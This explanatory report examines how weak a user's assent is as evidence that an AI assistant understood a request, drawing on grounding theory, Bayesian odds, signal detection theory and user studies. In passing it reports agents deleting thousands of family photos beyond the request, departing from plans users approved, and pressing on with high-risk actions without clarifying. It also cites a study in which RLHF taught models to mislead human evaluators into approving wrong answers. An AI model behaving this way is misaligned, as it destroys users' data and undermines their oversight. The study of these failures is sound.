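# How reliable is a user's yes as evidence that an AI understood?

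## What is a user agreeing to when they say the AI understood?

People ask AI assistants in ordinary language to answer questions, write code, or carry out tasks in other software. These requests leave a lot out. The assistant can guess what is missing, ask the user, or state its guess and continue once the user agrees. That agreement then counts as a sign that the assistant understood.

Assent here means any sign of agreement from a user, such as typing yes, clicking "approve" or carrying on without objecting. A restatement is the assistant's account of what the user wants, given so that the user can accept or correct it. A misreading is an interpretation that differs from what the user wanted in a way that matters to them.

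Suppose a user asks an assistant to clean up a team's shared folder. The assistant says it will remove whatever the team no longer needs and asks whether to go ahead. The user, thinking of duplicate drafts, says yes. The assistant then deletes every file that nobody has opened for a year, including signed contracts. The user answered sincerely, but the assistant's restatement fit both readings of the request, so the yes couldn't show whether they had the same one in mind.

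### Readings, plans, actions and results

The user in that example approved a restatement. Assistants also ask users to approve plans, single actions and finished results, and a yes covers something different in each case.

A user who says yes to a restatement of their request is confirming that it describes what they want. Saying yes to a plan also involves judging whether its steps are a good way to get there. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that drafts an editable plan with the user before it starts work, and lists four things such a plan might do. It can resolve an ambiguous request, bring in the user's knowledge of how the task should go, draw on the user's skill at planning, and make the agent's progress easier to follow. Only the first directly concerns whether the agent understood. A user may well approve a plan because the steps look competent, without considering what goal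 they serve.

A yes to a single action is even narrower, because it permits only that action. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents deliberately faulty requests and five ways to check with a simulated user, including a yes/no confirmation before a risky operation. The agents went ahead with high-risk actions in 70% of cases instead of stopping to clarify, so quite often there was no yes to interpret.

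A finished result gives the user something to look at, but by then the work is done. Anthropic's guide to its agent Claude Cowork, *Organize files by what's in them*, has an example similar to the shared folder. The agent first says it is happy to help organise the desktop, then sorts more than 180 items into five folders, and finally lists what it removed.

### Why a correct reading can still end badly

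A user approves a restatement before the work begins, so the approval cannot show that the AI will do the work correctly. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, dated 7 February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. By his account, it deleted about 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* put the number at over 15,000, and the deletion bypassed the Trash folder. Apple's support staff helped Davidov recover the photos. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation that a script had run a delete command on a folder that should have been empty but wasn't. An agent's account of its own error is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the error was in carrying out the request, and it could have happened even if Davidov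 had first approved a perfect restatement.

Plans have the same problem. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for tasks in web browsing, programming and a simulated household, then passed each plan to a general-purpose loop that picks one action at a time. They used a rule-based checker to test whether the agent's actions included every declared step in order. On three of the four benchmarks, between 12% and 45% of runs passed, depending on the model, and on the fourth, between 42% and 68% did. Long plans passed least often. With DeepSeek-V4 on one set of web tasks, 39% of plans with four or five steps passed, compared with 6% of plans with more than ten.

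An agent fails this strict check even if it sensibly skips a needless step, and no user had approved any of these plans, so the figures don't measure how often agents break agreements with users. Still, they suggest that an agent is held to the plan it shows a user only where the software enforces it. Oota and colleagues did get faithful execution from programs built to follow a given kind of plan. But an agent that follows its plan faithfully may carry out a bad plan that the user approved without much thought. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent and found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan.

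### How people establish that they have understood each other

The psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that telling or asking another person something takes more than uttering a sentence. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it, such as a yes. The utterance adds to what they share only when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes." They called this process grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, stressed that the criterion depends on the purpose and that two people can set it differently. In their example, a father teaching his five-year-old son a game keeps testing him long after the son is satisfied. Sorting screenshots and deleting a team's files also call for different criteria, and the user and the software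 may not be applying the same one.

Clark and Schaefer listed five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- continued attention
- starting on the relevant next turn
- an acknowledgement such as "uh huh" or "yeah"
- a demonstration, such as a paraphrase, of what the listener took the speaker to mean
- a verbatim repetition of what the speaker said

A listener who acknowledges a remark is claiming to have understood it. Other responses, such as an answer, show how the listener understood it, so the speaker can check. In one recorded conversation, a speaker asks who evaluates a property, and the other person answers that the building society's surveyor does. "No, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market," says the first, who could tell from the answer that the question had been misread. Had the listener said "I see", both would have carried on, each with a different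 question in mind.

Traum, in *On Clark and Schaefer’s Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, objected to ranking verbatim repetition at the top. He argued that a demonstration is usually better evidence, because a paraphrase shows some grasp of the words, while repeating them shows only that somebody heard them. Repetition is ideal for telephone numbers, where only the exact digits matter, and callers to British directory enquiries read the number back over 70% of the time. It is nearly useless for "clean up the folder", because an assistant that answers "I'll clean up the folder" hasn't shown how it interpreted the ambiguous request.

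Clark and Schaefer also explain why the yes itself is so weak. Each piece of evidence that someone has understood must itself be accepted, and to stop this going on forever, people expect each acceptance to be weaker than what it accepts. In one example, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says thanks. A user's yes to an AI's restatement plays the same role as that "yes". It can be weak because the repetition before it has already shown what the other speaker understood. If a restatement doesn't show what the AI understood, the user's yes can't confirm that the AI understood correctly.

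### How people and language models ask

Language models, at least those of a few years ago, tended to claim that they had understood. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a model to label the turns in logs of ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants acknowledged users' messages more often than the conversations warranted, which the researchers thought gave "a false sense of 'understanding'". Users sought or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and the assistants did so in 2% of theirs.

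That threefold gap is easy to misread because it compares users with assistants. In a third set of dialogues, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in about 2% of turns. Users corrected the assistant more often when it was a language model (18% of user turns) than when it was a person (3%). The tasks were different, and Shaikh and colleagues warn against direct comparison. But asking few questions does not by itself show that an assistant is a poor listener.

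People also check their understanding by acting first and then asking, which the models in one comparison never did. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues in which an "architect", who can see a target structure, directs a "builder" who places blocks in the game Minecraft. Human builders hardly ever asked about an ambiguous phrase such as "the red end". They placed the blocks and then asked "like that?". The models were more likely to ask about the phrase beforehand, but the best of them did so for only five of sixteen ambiguous references to places or objects, and the prompt had told them to ask whenever an instruction was unclear. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

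Asking "Like that?" after building something works well when a wrong block takes a second to remove. The architect can compare the finished piece with the target instead of interpreting a description of it. Asking only after deleting files would be disastrous unless the assistant worked on a copy.

Some newer models are better at choosing when to ask for clarification. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether models could work out which item a description refers to. GPT-5-mini tended to ask for clarification on items it found hard. Without the option to ask, it got 71% of those items right, compared with 91% of all items. The much smaller Qwen-7B asked less than once in a thousand times. An assistant that asks so rarely will sound equally sure whether it has read the user correctly or not, so the user has to notice any misreading.

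### Six conditions for a yes to be good evidence

A user's yes shows that the assistant understood only if the assistant's restatement of the request matches what it will act on. The user also has to read and understand the restatement, know clearly what they want, notice any mismatch between the two, and be willing to mention it. The assistant then has to interpret the reply correctly. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met.

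What an agent does may not match the plan it showed the user. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct from Reddit and classed 763 (11.5%) as departures from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. One paraphrased post reads, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." People post about what annoys them, so this share is weak evidence of how often such departures happen.

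A user may click yes without understanding what they have read. Traum's example is a message box that makes no sense and won't go away until the user clicks "okay". An agent creates the same problem when it asks permission to run a command the user cannot read. Length matters as well as jargon. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, observes that people establish understanding in larger portions when writing to each other than when talking, and a ten-step plan with one approve button requires the user to confirm a very large portion at once.

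Sometimes users don't yet know exactly what they want, so they can't compare the AI's understanding with it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a technology firm used Magentic-UI, which shows a plan, then the actions, then a final answer. Some changed the plan only after they saw the answer. The agent's mistakes may explain part of this, but people also find out what they want by seeing what they got. If such a user says yes early on, it means only that nothing has looked wrong yet.

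Misunderstandings can be hard to notice, even for users who read the output and know what they want. In a pilot reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), only six of 21 people identified an error that the experimenters had deliberately inserted, though it broke a requirement stated in the task. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate kinds of agent failure, the kinds rated most severe were also rated hardest to notice.

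A user who notices a misunderstanding may let it pass. Correcting someone takes extra turns, and Clark and Brennan hold that people try to keep the joint effort of a conversation down. In one of Clark and Schaefer's transcripts, a man asks for the name of a boy under discussion. The other speaker ignores the question and moves on to a different group of pupils. The man drops the question and says "ooh, that's nice", and anyone judging by that remark would conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

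The user's reply can also be misread. "Yeah" in conversation is often what linguists call a continuer, a signal to keep talking. It implies that the listener thinks they are following, not that they endorse what they heard. Madge and colleagues found that approvals such as "yeah, that's fine" often leave unclear what "that" refers to. If an assistant's message describes the folder, proposes a deletion rule and offers to email the team, "sounds good" might cover one of these or all three. Carrying on without comment is even weaker evidence because, as Traum points out, the person may simply be oblivious.

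A user may say yes to an AI's restatement of their request because they didn't read it carefully, don't know exactly what they want, missed a mistake or didn't want to point it out. That yes looks the same as one from a user who checked the restatement and found it correct. A careless reader, for example, approves good and bad restatements alike. The strength of a yes as evidence therefore depends on how much more often users say yes when the AI has understood them than when it hasn't, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio.

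### The user's authority over their own meaning

A user's yes can fail in many ways, but the case for relying on it is that the question is about the user's wishes, which users know better than anyone else does. A records manager who thinks deleting year-old files is unwise still couldn't say whether that was what the user meant.

In conversation, the person who asks a question has the authority to say what it meant. In the exchange about the property, "the surveyor" was a reasonable answer to the words spoken, but when the questioner said "no, I meant", both people dropped that answer without arguing over what the question had been. In Clark and Schaefer's account, the person who asked can always reject the answer as a misunderstanding, and the question is not fully established until that chance has passed. A user who knew clearly what they wanted and has read a specific restatement of it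 draws on the same authority when they say yes, and it is hard to name better evidence about whether the AI read the request correctly.

The user's authority does not extend to facts. The user can decide that old drafts should go, but whether a particular file is an old draft depends on the folder, and in a shared folder a colleague may know better. So a yes to "delete the old drafts" is good evidence that the assistant has the right rule, but hardly any evidence that it has listed the right files. Zheng and colleagues make a related distinction between feeling understood and receiving a correct answer. In their main experiment, some of the assistant's recommendations respected every preference the user had just expressed but broke a requirement of the task.

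## How much should a yes raise confidence that the AI understood?

The likelihood ratio of a yes is the share of the assistant's correct readings that users approve (the true acceptance rate) divided by the share of its wrong readings that they approve (the false acceptance rate). If users approve 90% of correct readings and 30% of wrong ones, the ratio is 3. If they approve both equally often, the ratio is 1, and a yes should not change the assistant's confidence.

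### The updating rule

Before the user answers, there is already some chance that the reading is right. It depends on how ambiguous the request is and how well the assistant usually copes with requests like it. Statisticians call this chance the prior. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that the reading is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1. A yes multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

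odds after a yes = prior odds × (true acceptance rate ÷ false acceptance rate)

To see why, write R for a right reading and W for a wrong one. The probability that the reading is right and the user says yes is P(R) × P(yes | R), where P(yes | R) means the probability of a yes given a right reading. For a wrong reading it is P(W) × P(yes | W). The odds after a yes are the ratio of these two products:

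P(R | yes) ÷ P(W | yes) = [P(R) ÷ P(W)] × [P(yes | R) ÷ P(yes | W)]

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the same formula for updating the odds that a patient has a disease after a test result. The rule also applies to a no, but the ratio is then the share of right readings that users reject divided by the share of wrong readings that they reject.

### An invented example

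Suppose an assistant understands 80% of requests correctly, and users say yes to 95% of its correct restatements and 60% of its wrong ones. These figures are invented. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or 1.58, which raises the odds that the assistant understood from 4:1 to 6.33:1, and confidence from 80% to only 86%. A no has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 0.125, which lowers the odds to 0.5:1 and confidence to 33%.

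In 1,000 such requests, the AI understands 800 correctly and misreads 200. Users say yes to 760 of the correct restatements and no to 40. They say yes to 120 of the incorrect ones and no to 80. Of the 880 restatements that users approve, 120 are therefore misreadings.

A no therefore changes the assistant's confidence far more than a yes does, partly because nos are rare. Asking the question doesn't change how many readings are right, so confidence after the answer, averaged over all requests, must still be 0.80. Users say yes 88% of the time, so each yes can raise confidence only slightly, while the few nos lower it a lot. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, which evaluates laboratory tests for a grapevine disease, gives a rule of thumb that a ratio between 2 and 5 makes a small difference and one above 10 a large difference. By that rule, the ratio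 of 1.58 for a yes is too low to count as even a small difference, while the ratio of 0.125 for a no counts as moderate.

Getting users to approve more of the correct restatements would hardly help. If they approved every correct restatement and still approved 60% of wrong ones, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.60, or 1.67. Cutting the false acceptance rate to 20% would raise the ratio to 4.75, and a yes would raise confidence to 0.95.

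Confidence after an answer also depends on the prior. If the assistant read 98% of requests correctly and users answered as before, a yes would raise confidence to 0.99 and a no would lower it to 0.86. Most nos would come from users rejecting a correct reading, perhaps by mistake or because they had changed their minds, so it would be better for the assistant to ask what was wrong than to discard the reading.

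### Why an approval rate is not an accuracy rate

In the invented example, users approve 88% of restatements and the assistant reads 80% of requests correctly. It would be easy to take the approval rate as a slightly flattering measure of accuracy, but the two figures are close only by accident. The approval rate mixes three quantities:

approval rate = true acceptance rate × share of right readings + false acceptance rate × share of wrong readings

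If users accepted 80% of wrong restatements instead of 60%, the same 88% approval rate would mean that only 53% of readings were right. If they accepted 20%, it would mean that 91% were right. At the original 60%, users would still approve 60% of the restatements from an assistant that misread every request.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* solves the equation for the unknown share. For user approval, the share of right readings equals (approval rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate). When users approve right and wrong readings equally often, the divisor is zero, and even a high approval rate is no evidence that the AI understood.

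Changes in approval can mislead in the same way. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, two thirds of the assistant's answers contained a planted error, whether or not it had asked clarifying questions first. Participants accepted 46% of answers unchanged when the assistant had not asked questions and 60% when it had. Some of that rise may be deserved, because the answers that followed questions matched preferences the participants had just stated. But anyone who judged accuracy by approval would have concluded that the assistant made fewer errors when it asked questions.

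The false acceptance rate also depends on how convincing the mistakes are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised correctness, and evaluators approved wrong outputs considerably more often than before. The models are old now, but the result is a reason not to assume that one model's false acceptance rate applies to another.

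### Why asking again adds little

An assistant that doubts a yes might ask the user to confirm it, but a second yes isn't separate evidence, because it comes from the same person looking at the same words. If it were separate, the two answers would multiply the odds that the assistant understood by 1.58 twice, or 2.51 in all.

Suppose half of users always say yes. The other half say yes to 90% of right readings and 20% of wrong ones, with each error independent of the others. These figures are also invented. They produce the earlier example's acceptance rates of 95% for right readings (the average of 100% and 90%) and 60% for wrong ones (the average of 100% and 20%).

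If the assistant shows the same restatement twice, users say yes both times to 90.5% of right readings (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²) and 52% of wrong ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2²), a ratio of 1.74. Confidence reaches 0.87, rather than the 0.91 we would get by squaring the ratio for a single yes. A user who has approved a wrong reading once has a five in six chance of being someone who approves everything, so a second yes is very likely.

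A third yes lowers the ratio slightly, to 1.72, and after ten yeses it is 1.35, lower than after one. A careful user would probably reject even a correct reading at least once in ten tries, so the longer an unbroken run of yeses gets, the more it suggests that the user isn't checking.

This also explains why a no is such strong evidence in the example. Only careful users say no, so every no reflects a careful judgement. A yes from a careful user would have a ratio of 4.5, but the assistant can't tell which users are careful, so it has to use the ratio across all users, which is only 1.58.

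Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, explain that such ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. Here, that means that if we already knew whether the AI's reading was right, one answer would not help us predict the other. In their example, a dog barks less when its owner, Carol, is home. The chance that she is home is 0.4 overall, 0.6 after six in the evening, and 0.6 when the dog is quiet. Because the dog responds to Carol and not to the time, the ratios can be multiplied, which gives a chance of 0.77 when it is after six and the dog is quiet. Two yeses from one user are not conditionally independent, because the same habit of agreeing produces both. When Salinas and Stanford simulated repeated medical tests with correlated results, treating the results as independent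 caused larger errors as the correlation and the number of repeats increased.

The invented example overstates the value of repeating a question because it assumes that careful users' mistakes are independent from one question to the next. Someone who took "whatever the team no longer needs" to mean duplicate drafts will probably take it that way again. A second check is more informative if it gives the user something different to judge, such as the names of the files the assistant would delete.

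### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to say yes

Two groups of users can have the same false acceptance rate for different reasons. One group may be unable to see what is wrong with a misreading, while the other suspects a mistake but says yes anyway. Signal detection theory treats the ability to tell a correct reading from a misreading as separate from the response threshold, which is how readily a person says yes whether or not the reading is correct.

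The theory supposes that each restatement gives the user some feeling of fit. Right restatements usually feel better than wrong ones, but the two overlap. The user says yes whenever the feeling passes a cut-off, called the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for both parts. Applied to assent, they read:

d′ = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

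c = −½ × [z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average feeling for right restatements and the average for wrong ones. When d′ is 0, the user cannot tell right restatements from wrong ones. c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between those averages, and it is negative when the user leans towards yes.

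The rates in the invented example give a d′ of 1.39 and a c of −0.95. The table changes only the threshold, keeping the same d′ and the prior of 0.80.

| Leaning | c | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Confidence after a yes | Confidence after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards yes | −0.95 | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| None | 0 | 75.7% | 24.3% | 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
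| Towards no | 0.95 | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Users in all three rows are equally good at telling correct restatements from incorrect ones. Leaning towards yes makes a user's no stronger evidence than their yes, and leaning towards no does the reverse. A yes from users who lean towards no is strong evidence, but they reject 60% of correct restatements, which would make the assistant tiresome to use.

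A remedy for poor discrimination may do nothing about a low threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty. Measures meant to sharpen their perception would therefore fail.

AI advice can also make people more willing to say yes without measurably improving their judgment. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design, but neither d′ nor accuracy differed significantly. Participants with more task knowledge had a higher d′ but the same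 threshold. A yes in this experiment meant "the theme is there", not "the AI understood me", so the results support the general point better than they support any particular figure. Clarifying questions had a comparable effect in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, raising acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 76% and of faulty ones from 39% to 52%. By the formulas above, that moves c from 0 to about −0.4 and leaves d′ near 0.6.

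Other changes do affect how well people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) found that having to write down why they accepted or rejected an AI's suggestions made students better at this, not simply more likely to reject.

Saying yes readily can be sensible. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) modelled people taking advice from an AI and found that a tendency to accept it improves their decisions when the AI is more accurate than they are. A user whose assistant is nearly always right has little reason to check each restatement closely. But the more readily that user agrees, the weaker a yes is as evidence that the assistant understood.

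Studies differ in what they count as a hit. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who look for errors in AI output, so a hit is a caught error. Defining a hit this way leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

The formulas also assume that the feelings of fit follow two bell curves of equal width, which yes-or-no answers alone cannot confirm. Researchers also should not pool users who differ widely. In the example with two kinds of user, the careful half have a d′ of 2.1 and the other half cannot discriminate at all, so the pooled d′ of 1.39 describes neither group.

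### What it takes to measure both rates

Estimating the two acceptance rates requires users' answers to both right and wrong readings, and a way to tell which readings were right without relying on those answers. Ordinary usage logs record the answers but seldom record whether the readings were right. Users often explain what was wrong when they say no, but they usually add nothing about the reading when they say yes.

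Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example from prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test result exceeds some threshold, so they know little about how many of the other men have the disease.

The effect on estimates from usage logs could be large. Suppose a company studies the 1,000 requests in the invented example and finds out whether the AI understood for every no but for only one yes in ten. It would know of 80 misreadings that users rejected and 12 that they approved, so the false acceptance rate would appear to be 13% instead of 60%. It would also know of 76 right readings that users approved and 40 that they rejected, for an apparent true acceptance rate of 66%. The likelihood ratio would appear to be 5.0, about three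 times its real value.

If the company had picked those yeses at random, it could correct the figures by counting each one ten times. But more often it will learn of an approved misreading only because something visibly went wrong. Random checks are also slow when misreadings are rare. If an assistant misreads 2% of requests, checking 2,500 requests will turn up about 50 misreadings. A false acceptance rate of 60% estimated from those 50 cases has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

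Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If every other response counts as acceptance, they accepted 90% of the correct ratings and 56% of the planted errors. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.6, close to the ratio in the invented example.

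Planting errors has its own drawbacks. Researchers must know the right reading, so they usually assign the task, and participants then check the answer against a written brief instead of their own wishes. The share of errors also tends to be unrealistic. Half of the suggestions in *Think Before You Accept* were flawed, far more than current models produce, and the researchers warn against treating its acceptance rates as estimates of everyday behaviour. In principle, this doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, which, as *Likelihood ratios* explains for medical tests, does not depend on how common the condition is. But people who keep finding mistakes may well start to look harder, which would change the ratio.

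## How often do people accept a misreading or an unwanted result?

In experiments where researchers planted faults in an AI's output, people accepted from about a quarter to nine tenths of the faults. The rate was lowest among people who earned a bonus for correct verdicts and highest among people who had no reason to suspect anything. In most of these experiments, people accepted sound output only slightly more often than faulty output, so their acceptance was weak evidence that the output was sound.

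People describe themselves as more careful than their acceptance rates suggest. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a survey of 1,503 people in the United States by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), many said they check what generative AI produces, for example against other sources online. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the 180 participants accepted nearly half of the faulty answers they saw, yet 143 of them said afterward that they always or often compare options and check details themselves when working with AI.

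### Faulty answers with and without clarifying questions

Each of those participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, planning a night in New York or finding a flat in Chicago. A written brief set three requirements for each decision. The lock, for instance, had to have a keypad, be installed within a week and let a neighbour in on each of eleven days to look after a cat. The assistant answered in about 200 words, with one paragraph for each part of the decision. Of the three answers each participant saw, one met every requirement and the other two each broke one, for example by proposing a seven-day access schedule for the eleven visits. The brief stayed on screen, so participants could find the fault by comparing it with the answer.

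For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences that the brief left open, such as whether they would rather fit the lock themselves, and then gave an answer that followed their choices. The other half got an answer straight away. Everyone could mark paragraphs to change and write a follow-up request, or choose to use the answer as it was. The instructions were to judge each answer against the requirements, with no mention of errors.

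| | Correct answers accepted unchanged | Faulty answers accepted unchanged | Likelihood ratio | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions first | 61% | 39% | 1.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 1.46 | 0.66 | −0.38 |

As the previous section noted, the questions mainly shifted people's threshold. The 0.1 rise in d′ could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.24 even if we treat every answer as independent. For an assistant that is right 80% of the time, these ratios mean that acceptance would raise confidence to 86% without questions and 85% with them, while a refusal would lower it to 72% and 67%.

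Clarifying questions can still be useful. Zheng and colleagues kept the share of faulty answers the same in both groups, so their experiment didn't test the main reason for asking, which is that an assistant with better information should make fewer mistakes. The questions did reduce requests for a different option on grounds of taste, from 19% of answers to 11%.

People who had answered questions felt better understood. They rated the assistant's grasp of their requirements and preferences at 5.4 out of 7, against 4.9 in the other group, and felt less need to double-check. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading an answer, while the others spent 81. The gap was similar for correct answers, so it can't just reflect time spent puzzling over faults. Their general trust in the assistant was not measurably higher.

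The effect was strongest for faults in matters the assistant had asked about. After questions, people accepted 60% of answers with such a fault and 43% of answers with a fault elsewhere. People accepted 76% of correct answers, so the likelihood ratios for acceptance are 1.27 and 1.77 respectively. People also named the fault less often when it was in a matter they had discussed (23%, compared with 37% for other faults).

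Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which their study design cannot distinguish. A topic may feel settled once it has come up in conversation, or a paragraph that carries out the reader's own choice may look right at a glance. For example, someone who has said they want to fit the lock themselves sees that the plan says so and misses that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. Either way, the question showed that the assistant had registered a preference about installation, and people seem to have taken this as a sign that it had also respected the deadline.

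### Noticing a fault and accepting it anyway

After the three tasks, the researchers explained each planted fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it at the time. The researchers could then compare these answers with what participants had done about the faulty paragraph.

| What people said afterwards | Faulty answers | Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | Named the fault in a request |
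|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the specific fault | 162 | 24% | 72% |
| Only suspected a problem | 84 | 90% | 1% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 92% | 4% |

A vague suspicion made almost no difference to what people did. They left about 220 of the 360 faulty paragraphs unchanged, and in about half of those cases they later said they had noticed or suspected something. That share is probably too high, because people can easily believe they spotted a fault once it has been pointed out. But if even some of those reports are accurate, people sometimes accept a faulty result despite having doubts they don't mention.

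Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Without questions, people sent back 39% of the correct answers, but they complained about a fault that wasn't there in only about 1% of all answers. They mostly wanted a different option or more information. Some refusals of faulty answers also missed the fault. People left 57% of faulty paragraphs alone but accepted only 39% of faulty answers whole, so in 18% of cases they kept the fault and asked for a change somewhere else.

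We can take taste out of the figures by counting a response as a no only if it names a broken requirement, and as a yes otherwise. The false acceptance rate is then 62% without questions and 70% with them, while the true acceptance rate is about 99% in both groups. The likelihood ratios are about 1.6 and 1.4, close to the earlier ones, so a yes is weak evidence however we treat matters of taste. A no becomes stronger evidence of a fault, because users who name a broken requirement are nearly always right, whereas a bare refusal is poor evidence.

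These rates describe people accepting a finished recommendation, and a misreading might be easier to catch in a one-line restatement. "You want the lock installed within two weeks" openly contradicts the brief, whereas people told of a two-week wait for a bracket have to work out that it would miss the deadline. The stakes were also low, since participants wouldn't have to live with the result. Someone planning a real holiday might well check whether the bracket would arrive in time.

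On the other hand, the researchers chose a kind of fault that was easy to find. In the pilot, six of 21 people found the broken requirement, but only one found a factual error, which required checking the answer against a supporting source. In the main experiment, people opened a source for fewer than half of the answers.

### Defending a choice one never made

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, came closer to testing a false restatement by telling people they had chosen something they had rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch choice blindness. Fifty people each picked the better AI response in 20 pairs. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, under a heading saying they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better.

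Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 182 (91%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. One had picked a response explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer comes from the planet Venus. After the swap, the same participant praised the rejected response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

The written justifications suggest that people missed the swaps in more than one way. In 42 cases the reasons matched the response on the page, so the participant had read it and taken it for their own choice. In 69 cases the reasons matched the response they had originally picked. Wu sees this as a sign of implicit memory, but these people may instead have assumed the page showed their choice and not reread it. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match with either response ("Good response. I like it").

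Here too, some people knew more than they said. Nine objected to none of the swaps at the time but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu doesn't report how often people objected to a page that showed their real choice. Even if nobody did, the likelihood ratio of going along with the page would be only 1.10 (1 ÷ 0.91), so an assistant could learn almost nothing from a user who carries on after being told "you chose this one".

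The design made it hard to object, though. Participants saw one unlabeled response, couldn't compare it with the other, and could object only by writing a protest in a box meant for something else. They also may not have cared much which response was chosen. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many pairs must have been hard to choose between. Participants would probably have reported more swaps if they had been asked a yes/no question about the choice with both responses in view.

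### Approving good and poor plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work on six simulated errands with an agent built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants saw each plan before the agent acted and said whether they trusted that carrying it out would give a correct outcome.

Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, trust in sound plans ranged from 81% to 97%, depending on the errand and the group, and trust in flawed plans ranged from 79% to 97%. Both averaged 87%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.0, so by this measure a user's trust in a plan was no evidence that the plan was good.

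That figure should be read carefully because most of the flaws were not misreadings. In one errand, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both transactions under one main step, but the agent could carry out only one action per main step, so the sale never happened. The tutorial had covered this rule. Still, the plan correctly described what the user wanted, so someone who approved it for that reason had judged correctly but failed to foresee how the software would behave.

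He and colleagues also graded the plans, but the grades sometimes didn't match how the errands turned out. One flawed plan, for paying off a credit card, lacked a step to look up the full card number, yet it led to a correct result in roughly three quarters of the runs where nobody could edit it. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the agent then picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of the unsupervised runs came out right. All three flawed plans were also for the errands that people in a pilot had rated as riskier. The ratio of 1.0 is therefore a rough estimate, but it suggests that people were responding to something the good and poor plans had in common, such as a tidy layout that covered most of the request.

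For the Japan trip, some participants had to approve each action before the agent took it, and could correct the choice of itinerary at that point. With this step, correct outcomes rose from 6% to 23%, but more than three quarters of the trips were still wrong.

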